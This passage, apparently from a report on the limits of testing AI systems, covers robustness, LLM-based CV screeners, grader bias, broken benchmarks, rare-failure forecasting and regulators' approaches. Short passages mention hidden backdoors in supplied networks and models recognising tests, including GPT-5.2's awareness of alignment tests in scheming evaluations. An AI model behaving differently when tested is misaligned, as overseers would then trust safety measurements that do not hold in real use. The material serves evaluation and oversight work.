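Even if a robust network is possible, it might have to be less accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In an invented medical example of that model, a scan has one strong sign of a collapsed lung, which is right for 95 per cent of patients, and 10,000 weak signs. Each weak sign averages +0.03 in patients with a collapsed lung and −0.03 in patients without one, but it varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, so it is almost useless on its own. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it points the right way for 99.9 per cent of patients.

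If someone shifts every weak sign by 0.06 in the wrong direction, the average gives the wrong diagnosis for 99.9 per cent of patients. A network that uses only the strong sign is still right for 95 per cent. No network can match both the average's accuracy on unaltered images and the strong sign's accuracy on altered ones. An image whose strong sign indicates a collapse and whose weak signs indicate a healthy lung may be an altered image of a collapse, as 95 per cent of altered collapses look like this, or an unaltered image of one of the 5 per cent of healthy patients with a misleading strong sign. The network has to give the same answer in both cases. Each percentage point of errors on unaltered images therefore allows at most 19 points of accuracy on altered ones, so a network that is 99 per cent accurate on unaltered images can be at most 19 per cent accurate on altered ones.

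Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real classes don't overlap in this way. In the image collections they measured, images of different classes differed by more than twice the usual perturbation limit. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and also withstand every change smaller than r. One such classifier gives each image the class of the nearest real image. An altered image is less than r from its original and more than r from every image of another class, so it is still classified correctly.

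For the faint line in the earlier example, the X-rays with and without the collapse differ by at most 10 grey levels per pixel. The noise clause allows changes of 2, so the maker can meet it and still classify both X-rays correctly, which would not be possible with a limit above 5. But the argument shows only that a suitable classifier exists. To build it, the maker would need every X-ray that could occur, with its correct answer. Where radiologists disagree, there may be no gap between the classes.

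Bunzel's comparison of defended and undefended networks showed that the loss of accuracy still occurred in practice in 2026. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) makes the assumption of many weak signs more plausible for X-rays. Neither result shows that the loss is unavoidable, since better training or more data might still reduce it. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem and Yang and colleagues' reply are both correct for the data they assume. Nobody has shown which assumption describes chest X-rays, so the maker has to measure accuracy on both unchanged and altered images.

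### Three kinds of limit

The table sorts these results, along with three from earlier sections, by what would have to change for the limit to disappear.

| Kind of limit | Result | Assumptions | What a tester can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| On any test | No general method finds ideal test sets (Howden) or certifies every safe program | Programs may run for ever or accept endlessly many inputs | Limit running time and input size, or prove one particular program safe |
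| On any test | No procedure decides the behaviour of every recurrent network or transformer encoder | Exact numbers and sequences of any length | Check the fixed-precision version, if it is small enough |
| On any test | No formal system proves that a string has very high complexity | None beyond a sound system | Prove compliance alone, which doesn't require a proof of complexity |
| On efficient tests | Verification is NP-complete | Some problems in NP have no fast solution | Try a verifier, as the network in question may be an easy case |
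| On efficient tests | A supplier can hide a backdoor | Certain cryptographic problems are intractable | Control the training, or prove the property for named inputs |
| Dependent on the data | Adversarial examples are unavoidable | Inputs fill most of the space | Search for them, and try to prove that there are none near named inputs |
| Dependent on the data | Robustness costs accuracy | The most useful signs are fragile and the classes overlap | Measure both on the same version of the network |
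| Dependent on the data | Nobody can bound the error after a shift from unlabelled inputs alone | The right answers may have changed | Label a random sample of the new inputs |

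## Testing systems built on large language models

A large language model is a neural network that takes almost any text and writes a reply, unlike the X-ray network, which takes an image of one size and returns one number. To write the reply, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Companies build these models into systems that screen job applications, and the AI Act classes such systems as high-risk.

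*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes how a typical system for screening job applicants works. It extracts facts from CVs and the job description, converts them into lists of numbers, scores each applicant by how well their CV matches the job description, and shortlists the highest scorers for recruiters to choose from. A language model can do everything up to the shortlist in one step. If that model comes from another company, the screening system's maker may be unable to inspect the model's weights or training data, but remains legally responsible for the whole system.

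Punzi and colleagues worked with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo to break the Act's main requirements into 94 items and 488 questions. The questions cover, among other things, how the maker chose the right answers for its tests and whether events at the model's supplier could cause errors. The supplier may update the model at any time, and the maker's earlier test results don't apply to the new version.

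### What changes when inputs and outputs are text

A tester could try to define a region around a CV, as for an X-ray, but no agreed distance separates harmless changes to a text from important ones. Changing "two years' experience" to "ten years' experience" alters one word and should raise the score, while turning a list into paragraphs alters nearly every line and should not change it. As with images, there are also far too many inputs to try, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 to the power 2,500 texts of 500 tokens.

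Few requirements can be written as a formula. "The score lies between 0 and 100" can, but "two CVs with the same qualifications get the same score" depends on someone judging which qualifications are the same. Exact verifiers would be of little use even with a formula, because small language models already have billions of weights.

The same CV can also get different scores on different runs, because the software usually picks each token at random according to the calculated probabilities. Even if the software always picks the most probable token, a rounding difference between machines can change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable.

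### Fixing the task and sampling realistic inputs

Without proofs, the maker has to rely on sampling, which requires test cases with known answers. Past hiring decisions are a poor source because recruiters make mistakes too. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) constructed cases with known answers instead. They collected 186 job descriptions and had language models write CVs that met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed some of these qualifications or added others that the employer preferred. In each resulting pair, one candidate has all the relevant qualifications of the other, plus at least one more.

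Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, chose the better candidate in 96 per cent of these pairs, but many of the models tested scored 95 per cent or less. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models did not reliably give the right response, which was to choose neither. These cases are easier than many real ones, in which applicants have different strengths, so Castleman and colleagues treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient.

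The test inputs should also resemble those the system will receive. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates measured after the model's release.

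For GPT-5.4, this method came closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories than assuming that the previous model's rate would continue, but it was not better overall. It did better where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in 8 of those 11 categories. Its worst prediction was 1.7 incidents per 100,000 replies, when the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software around the model, not to unrepresentative conversations.

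A screener's maker could similarly test a new version by running last year's applications through the complete system. If the maker has no past applications, other people's data may help, with some loss of accuracy. Williams and colleagues' forecasts for three models were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they used a public collection of conversations, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data.

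### Repeating runs and varying the wording

Suppose the maker of a CV screener tests it by running each of 200 CVs five times. This may show that an applicant makes the shortlist in only three of the five runs, which a single run could not show. But the 1,000 scores are not 1,000 independent cases, because five of them come from each CV.

In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether the presentation of a CV affects the score a language model gives it. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each CV in five forms: a plain list, a wordier version, paragraphs, polished prose, and text disordered in ways that file conversion can cause. A program rejected versions that lost facts or added skills. The models scored each CV separately, and the researchers compared the scores of two candidates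 for the same job.

| System | Stronger candidate scored higher | Decisions that changed with the presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 48.8% | 4.0% |

The keyword search was stable but poor at finding the stronger candidate, so a tester has to measure both stability and accuracy. Some of the changed decisions are less serious than they sound, because a tie that becomes a preference counts as a change, and a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified candidates. The maker of a screener should also run unchanged CVs repeatedly to find out how many decisions change by chance.

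Other researchers found less sensitivity. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 wordings of the instructions. Much of the apparent sensitivity came from rigid grading, which rejected correct answers that were phrased unexpectedly. Castleman and colleagues also got similar results with three wordings. Rigid grading of phrases can't explain Chen and Xiao's results, because they compared numerical scores. But they changed the CVs rather than the instructions, and their models had at most 8 billion weights, so larger models may be more stable. The maker should test the model that will go into the product, varying both the CVs and the instructions.

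An applicant may also write a CV specifically to manipulate the model, so results for honest applications do not cover deliberate attacks.

### Checking the grader

If the screener explains its scores in words, testers have to judge the explanations. They often leave this to a second language model, the grader, because people are slow and expensive. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which graders agreed with experts in 66 to 96 per cent of cases, with a median of 83 per cent. In one study, the grader agreed with at least one expert in 83 per cent of cases, but with the majority of experts in only 51 per cent.

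A grader can agree with human raters on most answers and still have a large bias. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grader and human raters agreed on 88.3 per cent of a model's answers to legal questions. The grader rejected 10.8 per cent that the raters considered correct, and accepted only 0.9 per cent that they considered wrong. As a result, the model's accuracy was 62.1 per cent by the grader's marks, compared with 72.0 per cent by the raters'.

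A tester who has checked the grader against people can correct for this:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − w) / (r − w)

Here r is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and w is the share of wrong answers it accepts. In this example, r is 61.2/72.0, or 85 per cent, and w is 0.9/28.0, or 3.2 per cent. If the grader accepts 70 per cent of another system's answers, the corrected accuracy is about 82 per cent. The confidence interval also has to include the uncertainty in r and w.

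The correction assumes that the grader makes the same kinds of errors on both systems' answers. *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal problems, casts doubt on this. On average, the grader's marks were within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' marks. But on whether the result was correct, its marks correlated less well with theirs for model-written solutions (0.62) than for human-written ones (0.76). People should therefore check the grader on a random sample of answers from the system under test, and again after a major change.

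Comparing several graders does not replace this check. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models gave different final verdicts on 39 per cent of CVs, so the result of a test that treats one model's verdicts as correct could depend heavily on which model the tester picks. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines 50 wordings of graders' instructions and finds no feature that consistently raises agreement between models.

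The best graders can still match people on some tasks. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa between people and the graders that passed its test ranged from 0.781 to 0.816, and the average between people was 0.801.

### How benchmarks fail

A benchmark is a shared test set that lets outsiders compare systems. Programming benchmarks can grade answers by running the submitted code, which avoids the problems of using a model as the grader. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from public software projects. A model has to change the code, and hidden tests check the result. Three software engineers reviewed each task before the benchmark was released in 2024.

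OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4 per cent). In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that nobody had requested.

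The 59.4 per cent applies only to the difficult tasks OpenAI selected. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the whole benchmark, though some of the unaudited tasks could also be flawed. The flaws still matter for comparing the best models, whose scores had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months.

The audit also found that some of the tasks and solutions were in models' training data, and that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the auditors considered almost impossible. A flawed test can thus reject a good solution from one model and accept a memorized solution from another. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

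OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark, while human engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. The engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks, so they could not find broken tasks that the filter had missed.

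The best models had reached 80.3 per cent on these tasks. If 30 per cent are broken, a model with that score must have passed some broken ones. This is possible because some tests accept incomplete solutions. The maker of a screener should therefore have people check a random sample of passes as well as failures. It should also keep its test CVs private, or write new ones for each version, so that the model cannot have learned the answers.

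### Forecasting rare failures

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test of practical size. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities as low as one in a billion, far too low to estimate by ordinary sampling. Rare failures still matter when a system is widely used. If each of a million uses independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent.

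Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from smaller samples. For each prompt (the text given to the model), they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that one run produces the failure. A prompt that has not yet caused a failure may still have a p above zero. They convert p into a score:

s = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, describes how the highest scores behave. Under fairly general conditions they follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, which gives a straight line:

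ln(1/n) = a · s(n) + b

Here s(n) is the score that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extends the line to larger n.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3. On the straight line, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts again shrinks the exponent to three quarters of its previous value.

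| Prompts | Exponent | Highest p to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |

In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used the extreme-value method to forecast the highest p among 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the extreme-value method.

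Such forecasts can warn a maker that a failure is likely, but they are too uncertain to prove it is rare enough. They also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source and that the ten highest scores already follow the straight line. Someone who adapts their prompts to the model would violate the first assumption. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for samples up to about 1,000 times larger than the test, but popular models receive billions of prompts a day.

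In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. Suppose a tester keeps the prompts that produce the worst tenth of answers, generates similar prompts from them, and repeats this twice more. If a fifth of the final prompts cause the failure, its probability is about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.0002. The researchers used as few as 200 runs to estimate how often models write extremely long answers. But their prompts came from an artificial random process, and they warn that the results are not failure rates in ordinary use.

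### When a model recognises a test

All these methods assume that the model behaves the same on test inputs as on real ones. If the model can tell them apart, it may behave better during tests. A bound on a screener's failure rate calculated from test runs would then not apply to real applications.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of runs from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations and 5.12 per cent of the team's simulated conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to explain most of its answers. The result for simulated conversations is a strong argument for using real inputs in tests.

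A model's ability to recognise a test when asked does not prove that it behaves differently in one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the numerical values inside each of six models, but differences in these values may reflect only the format of the text. Williams and colleagues also examined the reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes before it answers. In tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the model's developers did not intend, this reasoning showed awareness of an alignment test in 26.8 per cent of runs, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. According to a separate assessment, such awareness affected decisions more often in these tests than in simulated use.

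Measurements of how well models recognise tests depend on the method. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that the ranking of models could change depending on which model had produced the "real" conversations. A low recognition rate in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model will not recognise the next test. The screener's maker can reduce the problem by testing with real applications and the same software as in daily use, and by continuing to check random samples after release.

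### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want developers to prove safety instead of inferring it from samples. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes systems with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI stays within them. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm. Developers would have to provide evidence of safety above some level of risk or capability. The paper argues that such systems could be feasible and competitive with AI that has no guarantees.

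The vancomycin study described earlier has the same structure on a small scale. It also shows the main weakness of the approach, which is that someone still has to test how well the mathematical model describes real patients.

The model and the statement of acceptable effects would both be much harder to write for a recruitment screener. No equation predicts how well an applicant will do in a job, and people disagree about what counts as unfair treatment. Supporters can reply that a guarantee may be useful even if it covers only part of the system, such as the small network that Corsi and colleagues placed between a robot's large network and its actions. The maker of a screener could prove that its software deletes the name field before the language model receives a CV, and that the shortlist contains only people who applied. Both proofs would hold whatever the language model does, but neither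 would show that the screener picks the best applicants.

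## How aviation, road-vehicle and medical-device regulators deal with incomplete tests

Nobody can test aircraft, cars or medical devices completely, so regulators in all three sectors rely on a combination of tests, rules about the design process, limits on use, and checks after release. How much they rely on each varies by sector.

### The one-in-a-billion target in aviation

European and American rules for large airliners require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". Official guidance interprets this as at most about one failure of each kind per billion flight hours. Regulators derived the figure from accident records. Earlier airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system faults caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore allowed all systems together one catastrophic failure per 10 million hours. They assumed, somewhat arbitrarily,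 that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them. The rules also forbid designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

Butler and Finelli showed that no practical test can confirm a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. For hardware, engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of single parts, which are high enough to measure. If a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent computers will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that disables both, such as a fault in a shared power supply, they will fail together about once in 10 million hours. That is a hundred times too often, so engineers look for shared causes and separate the power supplies and wiring.

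A second copy of the same program doesn't help, because both copies produce the same error on the same input. The standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, therefore assigns no failure rate to software. It requires more development steps when a failure could do more harm. For the most critical programs, developers must trace every requirement to the code and the tests, achieve MC/DC, and have other people check much of the work. Regulators accept documentation of these steps when a failure rate can't be measured. No calculation can show that these steps limit failures to one in a billion hours, so regulators rely on the good record of earlier aircraft.

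### Learning assurance and the proposed European rules

Tracing requirements to code does not work for a neural network, because its behaviour depends on its weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of systems that learn from data. It addresses this with learning assurance, a documented process for finding and correcting errors in the data and the training.

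Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with design steps going down one side and matching tests going up the other. EASA uses a W because a trained network needs two rounds of checks. The developer first writes the requirements and operating conditions, collects data that represent those conditions, trains the network and tests it. The developer then converts the network into the version that will run on the aircraft and tests that version too, since rounding or compression may have changed its answers. Someone else checks the data and the training. For the invented X-ray network, that person could find that the training images included hardly any small collapses from one of the four scanners.

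Learning assurance can be just one part of the argument that an AI-based system is safe. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists AI assurance as one of EASA's four building blocks, alongside trustworthiness analysis, human factors, and safety risk mitigation. Safety risk mitigation means reducing the harm from errors that the developer could not rule out.

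EASA also wants the effort spent approving a tool to match how far people rely on it. A tool may need no approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. By that principle, an aircraft maker could use an unapproved verifier as long as a trusted program checks the certificate for each proof.

These rules are not yet in force. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), which it describes as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* calls the proposal the first step in a longer rulemaking task. In June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue of its guidance, open for comment until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations where the human user is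 remote or absent.

A joint industry committee has been writing a matching standard since 2019, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), gave June 2026 as the target publication date. But that month's annual report from the European standards body (EUROCAE, 2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. The committee plans to publish supporting information in June 2027, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

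### Scenario tests and standards for road vehicles

Kalra and Paddock's hundreds of millions of test miles are as impractical for a car maker as a billion test hours are for an aircraft maker. Car makers have long used ISO 26262, a standard for dangers that arise when a part such as a sensor or brake circuit breaks. But a network can overlook a pedestrian while every part works as designed, and ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers of this kind. It divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. The maker deals with known hazards by improving the car or restricting its use, and searches for unknown ones on roads and in simulation.

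Testers can estimate how often a new kind of hazard will appear, even though they can't list the unknown hazards. Suppose they sort 100,000 test drives by the most dangerous situation in each and find that 12 kinds of situation occurred exactly once. They can then use a method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good to estimate that about 12 of the next 100,000 drives will involve a kind not seen in the first 100,000. This estimate holds only for similar roads and weather, and it doesn't measure whether the car will cope with the new situations.

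A scenario test recreates one situation many times with different details. For a car cutting in, the tester can vary the gap, both cars' speeds, the angle, the light and the grip of the road. Ten values for each of these six quantities give a million versions. A simulator can run them all, but the result is only as good as the simulator and the choice of scenarios.

Two other documents deal with how to combine such results. UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It lists topics the argument has to address and requires an independent assessment, but sets no minimum test mileage or pass mark. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adapts the two ISO standards to AI and covers topics such as the choice of training data and the argument that the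 remaining errors are tolerable. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two texts on vehicles that can do all the driving under stated conditions. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for national rules in countries such as the United States, China and Canada. Both texts require a maker to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

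This is a stricter comparison than Kalra and Paddock's, because their average includes drunk and distracted drivers. If careful drivers cause half as many deaths per mile, the 275 million miles without a death become 550 million. The UN texts don't require such a test. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with pass/fail criteria.

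The maker must have an audited safety management system and test in simulation, on tracks and on roads. It must also show that its simulators are credible. The authority reviews the safety case and checks whether the scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. After release, the maker monitors the vehicles and reports serious events, and each vehicle records safety data. Because "competent and careful" has no numerical definition, two authorities could judge the same evidence differently. A guidance document is meant to reduce such differences, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists it for a meeting in September 2026.

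In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but the United Nations treaty notice (2026) gives a later date for the binding regulation. Countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The template creates no duties for makers until a country adopts it. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, says that signatories are expected to start the process of adopting all or part of it, and to explain in writing if they cannot.

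### Medical devices and changes planned in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require complete tests either. For the riskiest devices, the law requires "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Makers of many other devices can instead show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For software, this usually means comparing sensitivity and specificity on a test set.

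The FDA's main document on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends what makers should submit and how they should manage a device throughout its life. It includes an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model is for and how well it works. The document was still a non-binding draft in July 2026. An FDA priority list puts the final version on the B-list, the lower of two tiers. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that AI was also among the topics for the 2027 fiscal year.

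Updates are particularly difficult because earlier test results do not cover a retrained network. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets makers ask for approval of future changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make the changes it covers without a new application for each, as Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains. Other significant changes still need a new application.

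The maker of the X-ray network could plan to add a fifth scanner. It might promise to retrain the network on images from that scanner, test it on 800 new collapses, and release it only if the interval for sensitivity lies above 95 per cent on the new scanner and sensitivity on the old ones falls by at most one percentage point. Letting radiologists skip the unflagged X-rays would change the intended use, so the maker would need to submit a new application.

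The plan should also limit the number of attempts, because a maker who tests many versions may find one that passes by luck, even on fresh X-rays. Methods for this problem are still immature. *Science of Safe AI* reports that makers lack the statistical tools to rigorously evaluate medical models retrained on new patients' data.

After release, American makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused. These reports include only failures that somebody connects with the device. If the device misses a collapsed lung, but a radiologist finds it two hours later and the patient recovers, probably nobody will file a report. The device's sensitivity could therefore fall unnoticed unless someone labels a random sample of X-rays.

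For devices built on generative AI, which produces text or images, the FDA has published only a discussion paper, on 18 August 2026. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the FDA's proposal for a "competency assessment" modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Makers might also have to monitor their product's foundation model, which another company may update. The discussion paper sets no requirements, and comments are open until 19 October. RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach* reports more than 500 comments so far.

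### Technical measures where proof is missing

A manufacturer that narrows a product's operating conditions has less to demonstrate. If a driverless shuttle travels at 25 miles per hour instead of 50, a crash releases a quarter of the energy, and testers can leave out motorway scenarios. The shuttle then needs a reliable way to detect when it is about to leave its permitted roads or enter weather outside its permitted range.

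A runtime monitor is a program that checks a system while it is in use. It can easily check whether an X-ray comes from a listed scanner or whether half the image is black. *Science of Safe AI* points out that the main limit of such monitors is that the right answer is not available at run time. A monitor can detect that an image is unusual, but if it could always detect that the network's answer was wrong, the hospital could use the monitor in place of the network.

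When a network controls a machine, engineers can add a backup controller simple enough to verify. The network stays in charge only as long as the backup could still bring the machine to safety. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, the brakes respond after half a second, and they then slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is

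20 · 0.5 + 20² / (2 · 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

If the monitor checks the distance every tenth of a second, a car at constant speed moves 2 metres between checks, so the backup has to brake as soon as a check shows 52 metres or less. Engineers can prove that this rule prevents a collision whatever the network does, and doing so is much easier than proving anything about the network.

The proof assumes that the road has enough grip and that the measured distance to the obstacle is correct. If that distance comes from the same network that missed the obstacle, the backup will not brake, so it needs its own sensor, such as a radar. A sensor that reports obstacles too readily is also dangerous, because it makes the car brake hard for no reason in front of other traffic. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so they need a more capable backup than cars do.

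Human review is the oldest of these measures. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal situations. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the motoring federation FIA, describes drivers who trust hands-free systems too much and pay less attention to the road. Radiologists could react in the same way. In the earlier example with 10,000 X-rays, only three of the 9,111 that the network left unflagged showed a collapse. A radiologist reviewing those would find one collapse in about 3,000 X-rays, compared with one in 100 before the hospital installed the network, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare.

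### When the monitor and the network fail together

Suppose the maker adds a monitor that looks for a gap between the lung and the chest wall. An alarm from either program moves the X-ray to the top of the queue. The network misses 3 per cent of collapses and the monitor misses 10 per cent. Multiplying the two suggests that both miss only 0.3 per cent, or 30 collapses in 10,000.

But faint collapses are difficult for both programs. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 collapses are faint.

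| | Faint collapses | Clear collapses | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Missed by the network | 210 (21%) | 90 (1%) | 300 (3%) |
| Missed by the monitor | 550 (55%) | 450 (5%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Missed by both | 115.5 | 4.5 | 120 (1.2%) |

The bottom row multiplies the two rates within each group. For faint collapses this gives 0.21 × 0.55 × 1,000, or 115.5. The total is 120, four times the first estimate, although each program's overall error rate is the same as before. In general,

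P(both fail) = P(network fails) · P(monitor fails) + C

where C is the covariance, a measure of how far the two programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Here C is 0.9 percentage points. Even 120 may be too low, because some faint collapses are fainter than others and the two programs may fail together within that group as well.

Without evidence about C, the maker can only say that both programs miss the same collapse in at most 3 per cent of cases, since they cannot both fail more often than the network does. To show with 95 per cent confidence that this joint rate is below 0.3 per cent, the maker would need to test about 1,000 collapses and find none that both programs missed. A monitor that used a different kind of evidence, such as the patient's blood oxygen level, could lower C, but the maker would still have to measure C.

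### A safety case for the X-ray network

The UN rules describe a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. The main claim for the invented network could be that patients with a collapsed lung get treatment sooner on average, and that those the network misses don't wait dangerously long. The argument is that the main claim is true if five narrower claims are true. In this example, the maker has repeated the accuracy test with 800 new collapses, and the network flagged 776.

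| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The network reads only X-rays within its operating conditions | Tests of each condition in the hospital's software | The patient's record may wrongly say "standing" |
| 2. It flags at least 95 per cent of collapses | 776 of 800, with an interval from 95.6 to 98.0 per cent | This hospital's patients may differ from those in the test |
| 3. Scanner noise and small rotations hardly affect it | Random tests, and proofs for some of the 200 named X-rays | Real disturbances may differ from the simulated ones |
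| **4. A radiologist finds the missed collapses in time (weakest evidence)** | A hospital rule that a radiologist reads every X-ray within four hours | Nobody has measured how carefully radiologists read unflagged X-rays |
| 5. The maker will notice if sensitivity falls | A plan to label a random sample every month | A fall to 90 per cent could go unnoticed for months |

The fourth claim has the weakest support because its evidence is a rule about what people should do, and the rule may have been written before the network changed their work. The maker could test the claim by placing old X-rays with known collapses, unflagged, among the day's images. If radiologists find all the collapses in 59 such X-rays within four hours, the maker can state with 95 per cent confidence that they would miss or delay fewer than 5 per cent of similar cases. Radiologists who know about the trial may read more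 carefully than usual, so it should run long enough for them to get used to it.

Doubts about separate claims also add up. If the maker were 95 per cent confident in each of the five claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25 per cent. An assessor who approves each row separately could therefore be far too confident in the main claim.

### Whether safety cases invite one-sided arguments

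The company that writes a safety case usually wants to sell the product. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She recommended that they instead try to show how it could be unsafe.

In 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its makers and the air force had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the danger that caused the fire. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and they treated the work largely as paperwork.

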